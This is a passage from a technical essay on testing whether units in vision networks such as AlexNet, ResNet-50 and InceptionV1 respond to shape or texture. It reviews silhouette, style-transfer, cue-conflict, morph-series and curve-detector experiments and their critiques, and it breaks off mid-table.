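In the check most useful here, the researchers took the ten units in each layer that came closest to the V4 pattern and found which of 50,000 photographs activated them most. In the second layer, these units responded to lines and textures as readily as to object boundaries, and a patterned bedspread strongly activated one of them. In the third to fifth layers, the top photographs more often showed the boundary of an object. One unit responded to the lower edges of dogs' paws, and another to upward points such as wolf ears and steeples. A clear preference among drawn shapes therefore doesn't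 show that a unit responds specifically to object outlines in photographs, so the tester has to use both drawings and photographs.

Even a unit that fits the model perfectly could respond only to local contour and be unaffected by the rest of the shape, because the model depends on a single stretch of boundary and its direction from the centre.

### Texforms and phase-scrambled images

Testing a network only on silhouettes can't show how well it would do with texture and no outline. Long and Konkle (2018), in *The role of textural statistics vs. outer contours*, gave AlexNet four versions of the same 120 pictures of large and small animals and objects: the originals, silhouettes, phase-scrambled images and texforms. Phase scrambling keeps the amount of fine and coarse detail at each orientation but shifts the patterns relative to one another, which removes outlines. Texforms keep the texture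 and a coarse version of the form.

The researchers already knew that AlexNet's responses to the original pictures partly predict which pictures produce similar activity in the human visual system. They asked how much of this predictive power each altered version could account for. Texforms accounted for a substantial part. In the early layers, phase-scrambled images accounted for much of it and silhouettes for little. Silhouettes accounted for more than phase-scrambled images only in the last layer analysed.

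This fits the view that early layers carry mostly texture, but the way Long and Konkle measured activity makes that result more likely. They summed each filter's activations over the whole image, and a texture that covers the object adds more to the sum than a thin boundary does. They also compared groups of pictures across whole layers, so the result can't show what any single unit responds to.

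### Missing texture or an unfamiliar picture

A unit may fail to respond to a silhouette because texture such as fur is missing, or because the picture is unfamiliar and the earlier layers pass on unusual values. Geirhos and colleagues ran into this problem. The networks they tested recognised greyscale photographs as well as coloured ones, but did much worse than people on silhouettes and worse still on edge drawings. They acknowledged that networks perform poorly when the image type changes in this way, so they turned to cue-conflict images, which look more like photographs.

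Removing detail in stages helps to identify which missing features lower a unit's response. Suppose a unit gives 8.5 for a dog photograph, 8.3 in greyscale, 7.6 for a plain grey shaded dog and 1.2 for the silhouette. The response fell only slightly when the fur was removed but sharply when the inner contours and shading were removed, so the unit may need the eyes or muzzle. If the tester had compared only the photograph and the silhouette, they could have wrongly attributed the drop to the missing fur.

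In 2016, Kubilius, Bracci and Op de Beeck showed networks a set of drawings in colour, without colour and as black silhouettes. According to Baker and colleagues, the networks correctly named 80–90% of the coloured drawings, about 70% of those without colour and about 40% of the silhouettes. Coloured drawings are also unlike photographs, yet the networks recognised most of them, so an unfamiliar style alone does not prevent recognition.

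As another control, the tester can vary the fill. Giving the silhouette the dog's average tone and the background the lawn's average tone keeps the overall brightness and the contrast at the outline close to those of the photograph. VGG-19 recognised 20 black silhouettes on white but only 7 when the colours were swapped, although the outlines were identical and neither version had any texture. Baker and colleagues suggest that black shapes may do better because the training set includes objects photographed against bright light. The tester can also show the unit a shapeless blob with the same area and tone. If the unit responds to the blob as strongly as to the dog silhouette, a uniform patch is enough to activate it.

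Units known to respond to drawings provide a third check. Pospisil and colleagues identified many by layer and number, so anyone testing AlexNet can record them alongside the unit under test. If the wolf-ear unit in the fifth layer responds to a silhouette of a wolf and the unit under test does not, the silhouette still activates part of that layer. Two fourth-layer units responded more strongly to a plain white circle than to any of the 50,000 photographs.

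The check is less reassuring in layers near the output. In AlexNet's convolutional layers, the range of responses to the shapes was about as wide as the range for photographs, but in the last three layers it was only a third to a half as wide. Of the units most similar to V4 neurons, those in the final layer responded more than eight times as strongly to the best photograph as to the best shape. A weak response to a silhouette is therefore normal in these late layers, and the tester should compare it with the responses of other units in the same layer.

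Training a network on drawings removes their unfamiliarity. *Learning More by Seeing Less* (2025) found that networks trained first on line drawings had a stronger shape bias. This result shows what a network can learn. It does not explain why a unit in the original network did not respond to drawings, because the new training also changes the units.

### Silhouettes and newer models

The 2018 results describe networks now mainly of historical interest. Recent tests mostly use vision-language models, which take an image and a question and answer in words. In *BareBones*, Baranwal and colleagues tested 26 of these models, all from 2025 or earlier, on colour pictures and silhouettes from six collections. On 100 ImageNet classes, the average score for 16 models with downloadable weights fell from 41.4% with colour pictures to 6.2% with silhouettes. On thin objects such as combs, which have little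 surface texture to lose, it fell only from 47.5% to 46.5%.

The hardest collection had 1,160 Pokémon, and on it the company-run models differed enormously:

| Model | Colour picture | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 79.0% | 49.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 65.1% | 53.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 78.2% | 23.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 49.3% | 8.5% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 27.6% | 27.4% |

Baranwal and colleagues describe the collapse as universal and architectural, meaning that larger models of the same design would have the same problem, but their own figures don't support this. Claude Haiku 4.5's performance barely dropped, and the evidence on size comes only from downloadable models with up to 26 billion parameters. Dedicated fans name about 70% of first-generation Pokémon from silhouettes, compared with 58% for GPT-4.1.

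The test was also harsh. Every silhouette was white on black, the version that VGG-19 handled worst. The researchers acknowledge that shrinking the images to 200 pixels may have blurred small features. Some of the species have nearly identical outlines, yet the researchers accepted only the exact name, so "crow" would not count for "American crow". *Visual Language Models show widespread visual deficits on neuropsychological tests* (2025) scored its drawings and silhouettes more leniently, giving a point for the general category.

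Other results suggest that these models can recognise clean silhouettes. In *ChromouVQA* (2025), they did well on high-contrast silhouettes but failed when the figure was camouflaged in a coloured pattern. Models adapted to the task all scored above 65% on the silhouettes. In *Shape and Texture Recognition in Large Vision-Language Models* (Eppel, Bismut and Strugatski, 2025), models had to match a shape, without naming it, after its orientation, texture or surroundings changed. They did much worse than people, especially with abstract shapes that belong to no familiar class.

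These scores don't show where in a model the failure occurs. When the downloadable models got a Pokémon silhouette wrong, 79% of their answers were first-generation Pokémon, which make up only 20% of the collection. Baranwal and colleagues take this as a sign that the vision part failed and the language part fell back on common names. However, a model that registered the outline correctly but could not connect it to a name might guess the same way. Recording the activity of units in the vision part as it processes each photograph and its silhouette would help distinguish these explanations.

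## Changing the texture while keeping the shape

A picture of a dog with brickwork in place of fur keeps the muzzle, legs and shading inside the outline, which a silhouette removes. If a unit responds to it as strongly as to the original dog, the unit doesn't need fur to respond. Researchers make such pictures in four main ways, each of which changes something besides the texture. They still disagree about how far these side effects explain the field's best-known result, that networks trained on ImageNet rely more on texture than on shape.

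### Four ways to swap or remove texture

Neural style transfer combines the layout of one picture with the surface pattern of another. In *A Neural Algorithm of Artistic Style*, Gatys, Ecker and Bethge (2015) start from random noise and adjust the pixels step by step until the new picture comes close to two targets, both computed from activations in the network VGG-19. The layout target is the first picture's activations at every position in one deep layer, while the surface pattern target includes only certain statistics of the second picture's activations.

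These statistics record which channels are active together. If Fᵢₖ is the activation of channel i at position k, the statistic for channels i and j is

Gᵢⱼ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ Fⱼₖ.

The table of these sums for all pairs of channels in a layer is called the Gram matrix. Suppose one channel responds to fine lines and another to brown, and their activations at four positions are (2, 0, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 1, 0). Their sum is 2 × 1 + 2 × 1 = 4. If the brown lines move to the other two positions, giving (0, 2, 0, 2) and (0, 1, 0, 1), the sum is still 4. If only the brown moves and the lines stay in place, the sum drops to 0. Matching the Gram matrix therefore keeps the brown lines but not their positions. *Perceptual misalignment of texture representations in convolutional neural networks* (2026) describes how, without a layout target, the procedure produces a picture with the original's texture but not its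 spatial structure.

To combine the two pictures, the program minimises

L = α · L_content + β · L_style,

where each term adds up squared differences from its target. A larger β makes the texture clearer and the object harder to see. Gatys and colleagues acknowledge that usually no picture meets both targets exactly, and that the method can't completely separate content from style. They also found that matching deeper layers transfers larger structures. In the deepest layer they matched, each channel has a receptive field 156 pixels wide, most of the width of a 224-pixel picture. The "texture" of a chair can therefore include recognisable pieces of chair.

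A simpler method is to cut the object's outline out of a texture picture. This keeps the outline exact but loses the object's inner details, such as the eyes and the edge of a leg in front of the body. The cut-out may also contain parts of another object. Tartaglini, Vong and Lake (2022) point out both problems in *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines*. They started from style-transfer pictures instead and used the silhouette only to whiten the background, which keeps any inner contours that the style transfer preserved.

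With a 3D model, the tester can replace an object's surface pattern while keeping its outline, surface folds, viewpoint, lighting and background the same. Leclerc, Salman and colleagues (2021), in *3DB*, rendered everyday objects, such as a mug and a teapot, with seven animal skins, making 56 combinations. They tested ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, on pictures of objects it had recognised with their normal surfaces. After the swap, its accuracy fell by 90–95%, and its answers matched the skin more often than the object. The pitcher was an exception, and the network most often classified it as a "vase". The researchers suggest that vases in the training photographs have such varied surfaces that the network had to rely more on their shape. The method requires a good 3D model, and replacing the surface pattern removes any detail that is painted on instead of built into the geometry,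 which for many animal models includes the eyes.

The fourth method smooths the texture away without adding a new one. A bilateral filter replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours, and a neighbour counts for less if it is far away or differs in colour. In a simple greyscale version, the weight for a brightness difference Δ is exp(−Δ²/2σ²). With σ = 30, a hair 10 levels lighter than its neighbour has a weight of 0.95, so the two blend. A lawn pixel 120 levels lighter than the dog's coat has a weight of about 0.0003, so the dog's edge stays sharp. For the same reason, the filter can leave a zebra's stripes intact and erase a pale ear against a pale wall.

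### Checking that the outline survived

Filled silhouettes and 3D models keep the outline in the right place by construction, but it can still vanish if the new texture has the same tone as the background. Style transfer and smoothing can move or weaken the outline itself. Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, measured the damage on 800 ImageNet photographs. They used two measures of texture, the variance inside small windows and the share of fine detail, and two measures of shape. Edge similarity compares maps of edge strength before and after the edit, and gradient correlation compares how brightness changes from pixel to pixel. A value of 1 means that the edit left the property unchanged:

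| Edit | Local variance | Fine detail | Edge similarity | Gradient correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bilateral filter | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.74 | 0.86 |
| Ordinary (Gaussian) blur | 0.39 | 0.31 | 0.74 | 0.58 |
| Median filter | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.58 | 0.43 |
| Cutting into a 6 × 6 grid and shuffling | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 0.15 |

The bilateral filter was the best compromise, though it left about half of the texture by these measures. The scores cover the whole picture, so sharp edges in the background can produce a good score even if the dog is blurred. Someone testing a single unit can restrict the gradient correlation to a narrow band along the edge of the object's mask, or ask a few people to name the object from its shape.

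### The 2018 cue-conflict experiment

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer to put shape and texture in conflict. They started with 160 photographs of objects on white backgrounds and 48 texture pictures, all from 16 familiar classes such as cat, bottle and airplane. The four networks in the study had classified all of these pictures correctly. The researchers combined them into 1,280 cue-conflict images, such as a cat's shape with an elephant's skin, and excluded from the analysis any image whose shape and texture came from the same class.

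Ten people saw each image for 200 milliseconds, followed by a burst of visual noise, and then had a second and a half to click on one of 16 icons. The instructions told them that no answer was right or wrong. For the networks, the researchers grouped the relevant ImageNet classes into the same 16 categories. They then calculated

shape bias = nₛ / (nₛ + nₜ),

where nₛ is the number of answers that match the shape and nₜ is the number that match the texture. If a network names the shape of 20 images, the texture of 60 and something else for another 20, its shape bias is 20/80 = 25%, and the last 20 images don't count at all. The results were:

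| | Shape bias |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

The preference for texture also appeared in very deep, wide and compact networks, and in a network trained on a different photograph collection, Open Images.

To find out whether the preference for texture came from the network's design or its training, the researchers repainted every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting. They used the style transfer method from *Arbitrary Style Transfer in Real-time with Adaptive Instance Normalization* (2017), which is nearly a thousand times faster than the original method. In the resulting dataset, Stylized-ImageNet, a dog may have the brushwork of any painting, so surface patterns no longer predict the class. A ResNet-50 trained on it had a shape bias of 81%, so the architecture does not force a network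 to prefer texture.

The stylised pictures are hard to classify from small patches. Networks with receptive fields restricted to 9 pixels had the right class among their top five answers for 70% of ordinary ImageNet pictures but only 10% of stylised ones. Training ResNet-50 on stylised pictures alone reduced its top-five accuracy on ordinary photographs from 92.9% to 82.6%. Training it on both kinds and then fine-tuning on ordinary photographs gave 93.3%, slightly better than the original network's 92.9%. The network trained on stylised pictures was also more accurate on most kinds of distorted images, but not on blurred ones.

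### Three complaints about the images

Burgert and colleagues argue that the design of the 2018 experiment pushed networks towards texture and people towards shape. They first object that the texture cue contained more than texture. One image combines the shape of a boat with a texture taken from chairs, which includes the chairs' colours and pieces of their outlines. A network that answers "chair" may have recognised a chair leg, which is local shape.

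A second criticism of style transfer is that it changes the background as well as the object. An airplane image with a clock texture has clock patterns across the whole frame, while the airplane's contour occupies a thin strip. Convolutional networks add up evidence from all positions, so the texture has an advantage even if the network has no bias toward texture.

Tartaglini and colleagues had already tested the effect of the background. They faded it to white in six steps and compared three images at a time: an anchor, an image with the same shape and another texture, and an image with the same texture and another shape. They counted a shape choice when the anchor's activations just before the final layer were more similar to those for the image with the same shape. With the original backgrounds, ResNet-50 chose shape in 2% of trials. With fully white backgrounds, it did so slightly more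 than half the time, while the vision transformers reached 70–80%. Networks trained with labels showed a very similar pattern in the original classification test.

This shows that the background accounts for much of the measured bias, but the new test made shape choices easy in another way. The two images with matching shapes came from the same source photograph, so their outlines were identical and, at first, in the same position. Even an untrained ResNet-50 showed a fairly strong shape bias. When the researchers moved the objects to random positions, all the models still chose shape more than half the time. But with 16 unfamiliar shapes and 16 new textures, some models preferred texture when the shapes were large. A larger shape displays more of its texture, so object size can change the result even when the background is blank.

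The third complaint is that people answered by clicking on silhouette icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. This could explain only part of the human result, because when Geirhos and colleagues told ten other people in a control experiment to ignore the shapes and report the textures, even they often chose the shape. In the original study, the researchers also tested filled silhouettes on white backgrounds, which partly addresses the second complaint. The networks' texture bias was weaker on these images, and the researchers considered them harder to interpret because they don't separate shape and texture cleanly.

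### Removing one cue at a time

A network that prefers one cue when shape and texture conflict may still classify images well without that cue, so the preference doesn't show how much the network normally depends on it. To measure dependence, Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time and checked how much accuracy remained. They used 50 photographs for each of 16 classes. A bilateral filter reduced texture, and shuffling the pieces of a 3 × 3 grid disrupted overall form, or "global shape". A 6 × 6 grid also broke up local shape, because its pieces are only about 37 pixels wide. Twenty people classified the same pictures by clicking on words instead of icons.

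The table gives the share of the original accuracy that remained:

| | Texture reduced | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 98% | 97% | 76% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 80% | 83% | 28% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 87% | 94% | 62% |
| ConvNeXtV2, a modern convolutional network | 93% | 95% | 65% |
| Vision transformer | 92% | 93% | 64% |
| CLIP, a transformer trained on captioned images | 95% | 96% | 76% |

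The researchers concluded that convolutional networks depend mainly on local shape and have no inherent texture bias. Modern training more than doubled what the same ResNet-50 retained in the last column. Some other modern networks still scored low in that column, including EfficientNet at 24%, so the training method is not the only influence. The training images also matter. Networks trained on satellite pictures depended much more on texture, and those trained on medical images often depended on colour.

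The comparison between 80% and 28% is uneven because, by the researchers' measurements, the filter left about half of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 15–21% of the shape. A stronger filter would probably have lowered the 80% figure. The shuffle also cuts through any surface pattern larger than 37 pixels and adds ten straight seams. The measurements don't capture this damage because the formula caps the texture score at 1. Burgert and colleagues acknowledge that their edits only reduce a cue and can introduce artefacts.

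The choice of photographs also matters. The researchers mostly picked those that a ResNet-50 had classified most confidently, so the network could lose some evidence and still classify them correctly. Across all 1,000 ImageNet classes, ResNet-50 kept an average of 62% of its accuracy with reduced texture and 24% with disrupted local shape. Reducing texture still did less harm than disrupting local shape, and this held for 88% of the classes. But the network was not independent of texture, since it lost more than a third of its accuracy when the filter removed only part of it.

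### Leaking cues and a misleading ratio

Kim and colleagues examined the original cue-conflict images. If these images preserved the objects' shapes, networks should recognise the shapes best in classes they also recognise well from silhouettes. The researchers found little such correlation for silhouettes, but they did find one for edge drawings. The texture cues also correlated with performance on pure shape pictures, which suggests that the textures contained shape information. The balance between shape and texture was also uncontrolled. In one image, an elephant texture makes a keyboard's shape unrecognisable.

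Their second objection is to the shape-bias formula. A network that names the shape in 8% of images and the texture in 2% has a shape bias of 8/(8 + 2) = 80%. A network that names the shape in 80% and the texture in 20% has the same shape bias, although it recognises each cue ten times as often. A network's shape bias can therefore rise because it has become worse at recognising texture, with no improvement on shape.

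Adversarial training, in which a network learns from pictures with tiny changes designed to cause mistakes, can raise a network's shape bias while making it worse at recognising shapes. Kim and colleagues report that one strong version raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 74%. On their own test, its score for recognising shapes fell from 0.56 to 0.43, and its score for textures fell from 0.57 to 0.50.

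The restricted list of answers also distorts the results. Suppose a network's first choice is "rabbit" and its second is "cat". If rabbits aren't on the list, the test records "cat", and the network appears to have recognised a cat's shape.

As a replacement, the researchers made 6,000 pictures from 20 classes. For ten classes with distinctive shapes, such as hourglasses, they separated the object from its background, blurred its surface and drew its remaining contours in white on black. For ten classes with distinctive textures, such as strawberries, they cut patches from inside the object and rearranged them. Each picture therefore contains only one cue. They compared the old and new sets with people and with convolutional networks choosing from the full range of classes:

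| | Old set, shape | Old set, texture | New set, shape | New set, texture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's accuracy | 78% | 42% | 99% | 87% |
| Agreement among people | 0.73 | 0.29 | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Networks' accuracy | 4% | 21% | 46% | 63% |

The agreement score is Fleiss' kappa, which is 1 when everyone gives the same answers and 0 when they agree no more often than by chance. The low value for the old textures is strong evidence that people often couldn't tell what those textures were supposed to be. The networks' scores are harder to compare between the old and new sets. A network gives one answer for each old image, and that answer can't match both the shape and the texture, so the two accuracies can't both be high, as they can in the new set.

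Instead of counting only first choices, Kim and colleagues score the position of the correct class in the network's ranking of all classes:

sensitivity = (1/N) Σ 1/rᵢ,

where N is the number of pictures and rᵢ is the rank of the correct class for picture i. If the correct class comes first, second and hundredth for three pictures, the score is (1 + 0.5 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.50. Shape and texture have separate scores, so weakness on one can't pass for strength on the other. ResNet-50 scored 0.563 for shape and 0.568 for texture, almost exactly even. A network with 9-pixel receptive fields scored 0.05 and 0.72, as one would expect if it can see only small patches.

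The new test has weaknesses too. It presents shape and texture in separate images, so it measures how well a network recognises each cue but not which one it would follow if they conflicted. The even result for ResNet-50 also depends on the 20 classes, because harder textures or easier shapes would shift it towards shape. With less distinctive classes, none of the four kinds of training that the researchers expected to increase shape preference had a statistically significant effect. The test's white contours on black are also as unlike photographs as the outline drawings that earlier networks failed to recognise.

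### What remains of the texture bias

The 2018 result still supports the narrower claim that when a strong texture competes with a shape, convolutional networks with standard ImageNet training usually classify the image by its texture, while people usually classify it by its shape. Texture spilling into the background can't fully explain this, because Leclerc and colleagues changed only the object's surface and still found that ResNet-18 followed the texture more often. The finding that training can shift the preference also stands. But the experiment doesn't show that these networks depend mainly on texture when they classify ordinary photographs, and later tests suggest that local shape matters at least as much.

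Geirhos and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply to either critique. Before the critiques came out, Geirhos co-wrote *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024), which used cue-conflict images to test vision-language models. Asking these models to identify the texture changed their answers considerably, while asking for the shape often gave much the same result as a neutral question. But wording alone did not fundamentally change which cue they relied on. According to *Steering What VLMs Should See Beyond the Limits of Prompting* (2026), such models are more shape-biased than their vision encoders, the parts that process the picture, so their answers are not a reliable indication of what a unit in the encoder responds to.

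The highest shape bias among the networks discussed here comes from a training method modelled on infant eyesight. In *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025) began training with blurred pictures that had little colour and no weak contrasts, then gradually improved them to follow human vision from birth to age 25. On 1.5 million photographs, the version tuned for shape reached a shape bias of 90%, compared with 34% for the same ResNet-50 design after normal training. Another version reached 70% and was also more accurate than the normal network (65.0% against 63.0%). All the other models they tested had a lower shape bias, including large vision-language models that have since been superseded.

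Blur mattered less than contrast. In one series, the contrast changes alone gave a shape bias of 73% and blur alone gave 41%, compared with 85% for all three changes together. Lu and colleagues explain that strong contrasts in a blurred picture mostly mark the large structure of an object, while weak ones mostly carry texture.

The study also supports the warning about relying on a single score. It tested networks on scenes whose parts together form a large hidden shape. A ResNet-50 with normal training identified the shape in 9% of cases. A version trained on stylised pictures, which has a high shape bias, did so in only 14%, while the version trained on the infant "diet" reached 36%. Training on stylised pictures may teach a network to ignore surface patterns without teaching it to combine distant parts into a whole.

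### Texture swaps when recording one unit

Recording a unit's activation avoids several of these problems because it involves no icons, no restricted list of classes and no discarded answers. The pictures still have flaws, which can lead the tester to describe the unit wrongly.

The most obvious danger is that the texture picture carries shapes into the new image. A unit that responds to chair legs could be mistaken for a texture unit because it fires for the boat with the chair "texture", just as the bottle-neck unit fires for a wall of bottles. Islam and colleagues used stylised pictures to estimate how many units in a layer encode shape or texture, and such counts can contain the same error. To check a single unit, the tester can cut the texture picture into patches smaller than a chair leg and rearrange them. If the unit stops firing, it was probably responding to local shape; if it still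 fires, texture or colour is the better explanation.

Background texture matters most when the tester averages a unit's activation over the image. Suppose a fur unit has a 13 × 13 activation map (169 positions) and outputs 6 wherever there is fur and 0 elsewhere. A dog in an ordinary photo covers 40 positions, so the average is 40 × 6/169 ≈ 1.4. If style transfer spreads fur over a whole picture of a car, the average rises to 6, although the maximum is 6 for both images. The tester can avoid this problem by pasting the original background back around the object or by averaging only over positions on the object.

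The opposite mistake is possible with a unit that responds to outlines. If the new texture hides the outline, the unit's activation falls, and the tester may conclude that the unit depended on the original texture. Making several versions of the image with different values of α and β helps distinguish these two explanations. If the unit responds to the outline, its activation should recover as the outline becomes visible, even while the new texture is still clearly visible.

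Another flaw of style transfer is that it builds its pictures from a network's own activations, which matters little for class labels but a great deal for units. In the Gram matrix, the entry for a channel paired with itself is Gᵢᵢ = Σₖ Fᵢₖ², the sum of that channel's squared activations. If the unit under test is in one of the VGG-19 layers used to match the texture, style transfer has pushed this sum towards its value for the texture picture. The unit's overall response will then tend to follow the texture, whatever the unit detects. A unit in the layer used for the layout will tend to follow the shape for the same reason. The tester should therefore make the pictures with a different network or with a 3D model, which involves no network.

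A unit's score can have the same fault as the shape-bias formula. If the tester divides the unit's response to shape by the sum of its responses to shape and texture, activations of 0.08 for shape and 0.02 for texture give the same score as 8 and 2, even though the first unit barely responds to either. The tester can avoid this by reporting both activations alongside the unit's response to the original photograph.

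For the dog unit, a sound test would use several textures, such as brickwork and knitted wool, and a control image in which the same software puts the fur back. Suppose the unit gives 0.5 for plain grey, 8.5 for the photograph, 8.1 for the restored fur, 6.9 for brickwork and 7.3 for wool. Measured above the grey baseline, the restored fur keeps 0.95 of the response to the photograph, brickwork 0.80 and wool 0.85. The editing itself barely reduced the response, and the response clearly doesn't require fur. The unit could still be responding either to the whole outline or to an ear that kept its shape under every texture.

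## Morphing and rotating an object in small steps

Replacing a dog's fur with brickwork changes the picture all at once. If the unit's activation falls from 8.5 to 2, the tester knows that the change mattered, but not how much change it took to lower the activation. A morph series is a row of images that change from one endpoint to another in small, controlled steps, and the tester plots the unit's activation at each step. The tester can vary pose the same way, by turning a 3D model of a dog a few degrees at a time while keeping its coat the same.

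### Building the series

The simplest method is to cross-fade the pixels. If A and B are the endpoint pictures and t goes from 0 to 1, each step shows

(1 − t)A + tB.

The halfway blend of a dog and a car is a double exposure, with both outlines at half strength and no shape in between. The series therefore changes the contrast of two fixed outlines. A first-layer filter only multiplies and adds, so its sum for a blend is the same blend of its sums for the endpoints. A filter that gives 4 for the dog and −2 for the car gives 1 at the halfway point, whatever pattern it detects.

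Warping produces real intermediate shapes. The tester marks matching points on both objects, such as the ear tips and paws, and a program moves each point in a straight line from its position in the first picture to its position in the second. At each step, the program stretches both pictures to fit the intermediate points and then blends their colours, so the outlines coincide. This works well for a dog and a wolf but badly for a dog and a bottle, which has nothing to match an ear. Warping also changes the texture along with the outline, because where the body becomes twice as wide, so do the hairs.

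Warping can change an object's shape gradually without morphing it into a second object. For *Robust encoding of natural stimuli by neuronal response sequences in monkey visual cortex*, physiologists smoothly distorted pictures of natural scenes in 20 steps, until the pictures lost their meaningful content but kept their basic visual structure. They showed the monkeys only the last step. Someone testing a network unit could show it all 20 steps and find where its response fades.

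If a program draws the shape, the tester can change one setting, such as the radius of a curve, and know exactly what changed at each step. But the pictures are then drawings, which are unfamiliar to the network in the same way silhouettes are.

An image generator, a network that turns a list of numbers called a latent code into a realistic picture, avoids that problem. Moving in equal steps from one code to another gives a series in which every image may pass for a photograph, but a single step can change an animal's ears, its coat and the lawn together. The generator also limits what can appear. In *Neuronal Tuning Aligns Dynamically with Object- and Texture Manifolds across the Visual Hierarchy*, Wang and Ponce (2026) used generators geared to textures and to objects, with a program that kept adjusting the code according to the responses of a neuron in a monkey's brain.

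### One series for outline and one for texture

Two separate morph series can show whether a unit responds to outline or texture. One changes the outline from dog to armchair while keeping the fur, and the other changes the fur to brickwork while keeping the dog outline. A single morph from a furry dog to a leather armchair changes both together, so a drop in the unit's response can't show which change caused it.

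For the outline series, the tester can move points on the edge of the dog's mask and fill each new outline from one large sheet of fur. This keeps the size and direction of the hairs constant, whereas warping the dog's own coat would change them. All the outlines should have the same area, because a larger one shows more fur. This method removes the eyes and muzzle, so the tester should first check that the unit responds to a fur-filled dog outline.

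The texture series is harder to build because cross-fading fur into brickwork shows both textures at once instead of one in between. A better method changes the pattern's statistics. In *Neuronal and Behavioral Responses to Naturalistic Texture Images in Macaque Monkeys*, Ziemba, Goris and colleagues (2024) made a series that runs from natural-looking texture to phase-randomised noise. Two monkeys judged which end each sample resembled more, while the researchers recorded from neurons in V1 and V2, the first two visual areas of the cortex. Single neurons carried much less information about the texture than the animals' choices did. Similarly, a shallow slope for one network unit doesn't mean the network can't tell the textures apart.

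Results for a dog unit might look like this:

| Series | Start | 25% | 50% | 75% | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog outline to armchair outline, same fur | 8.0 | 7.6 | 4.9 | 1.8 | 1.1 |
| Fur to brickwork, same dog outline | 8.0 | 7.8 | 7.5 | 7.1 | 6.9 |

The unit's response holds up when the texture changes but drops when the outline changes. However, the two rows have no common scale, and an armchair may differ more from a dog than brick does from fur. Running both series on other units in the same layer helps check for this. If many of their responses also change a lot with the outline and little with the texture, the pattern reflects the pictures more than the unit.

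### Photographs that dissolve into texture

Some image series keep the texture and gradually destroy the arrangement. In *Selectivity of neurons in macaque V4 for object and texture images*, Lieber et al. (2025) used a program that measures a photograph's texture statistics and builds a new picture with the same statistics. They varied the size of the regions in which the program measured these statistics. Small regions keep every piece of the scene near its original place, so the picture looks almost like the photograph, while large regions preserve only the texture.

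V4 neurons responded as strongly to the scrambled pictures as to the photographs, but groups of neurons were 50% better at telling two photographs apart than at telling two scrambled pictures apart, so they did carry information about shape. Comparing only average responses would have missed this. The same could be true of a network unit, so a tester should use many photographs at each level of scrambling and compare the spread of activations as well as the mean.

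The steps also had very unequal effects in *Responses of neurons in macaque V4 to object and texture images*, which reports recordings from two monkeys. Responses to partly scrambled pictures were closer to those for fully scrambled pictures than to those for photographs, even when the change was hard to see. A network-based measure that imitates human judgements of image damage showed the same pattern, but standard measures of image similarity did not. The neurons' sensitivity to the difference between photographs and scrambled pictures peaked 190 milliseconds after the response began. This delay suggests that the sensitivity depends partly on signals circulating within the brain, which have no equivalent in a convolutional network that processes an image in a single pass.

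These results come from V4, and the later inferotemporal cortex may behave differently. *Texture bias in primate ventral visual cortex* independently varied the shape, texture and pose of unfamiliar objects. Inferotemporal responses clustered by texture more than by shape, although they carried information about both.

### Drawing curves for the curve detectors

The most thorough tests of this kind on network units are the 2020 experiments on curve detectors in InceptionV1, in which the researchers distinguished causality, generality, purity and family. They focused on ten units in one early layer, especially one of them. That unit's activation before the ReLU averaged about −200 across photographs, and it fired in only 11% of cases.

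They began with photographs. Without seeing the unit's activations, one researcher sorted more than 800 image patches by hand into curves at the preferred angle, imperfect curves, curves at a clearly different angle, and unrelated patches. The strongest activations came almost entirely from curves. Strong activations are rare, though, and most of the patches labelled as curves came from the much larger number that activated the unit weakly or not at all. When the researchers weighted each activation by its size and frequency, curves and imperfect curves made up 55% of the total. They attribute much of the remainder to faint curves that the sorter missed. This is plausible, but relying on that explanation makes the evidence that the unit responds only to curves weaker than the strongest activations suggest.

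Next, they rotated natural images and recorded the responses of all the curve detectors in the layer. Each unit's activation peaked around its preferred angle, and as one unit's response faded, another's rose.

Drawn curves allowed finer control, so the researchers varied orientation and radius together and charted one unit's activation for every combination. The best curves produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the average for photographs, so at this depth a plain drawing can activate a unit far more than almost any photograph does. On the chart, the region of strong response was roughly triangular. A tight curve activated the unit over a wide range of orientations because it contains edges in many directions, while a nearly straight one had to lie at almost exactly the right angle. Changing the colour or filling in the shape made little difference.

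Straight edges slightly activated the units that respond to curves, so these units might have been detecting only an edge's orientation. To check this, the researchers drew angles made of two straight arms. A unit responded weakly when one arm lay along its preferred orientation and more strongly when both arms fitted its preferred curve. The researchers then rounded off the corner in steps, and the unit's peak activation rose with every step. This is good evidence that the unit responds to curvature itself, because well-aligned straight arms never activated it as much as a true arc did.

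The charts also had thin streaks in which a barely visible change of angle or radius moved the activation by several standard deviations. Units as early as the second layer had the same sensitivity. A tester who uses only five images could easily land on one of these streaks and report a boundary that isn't there. Averaging the activations over several slightly different versions of each step is safer.

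Curves alone can also suggest the wrong name for a unit. One unit in the next layer looked like a detector for upward curves, but it also responded at two other angles. Photographs showed that it responds to the tops of cups and pans seen at a slant, so the researchers call it a detector of tilted circles in 3D.

Even the main curve detectors have a slight preference for texture. They respond a little more when short lines stick out at right angles along the curve, like the teeth of a comb. The researchers suggest that this may help the network detect fur, but they have not confirmed it. If so, removing the fur from a furry outline would slightly reduce activation even in these units, which respond mostly to shape.

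### Reading the response curve

A sharp bend in the plot need not mark a category boundary. Suppose the sum that a unit computes rises evenly from −2 to +2 over nine images:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
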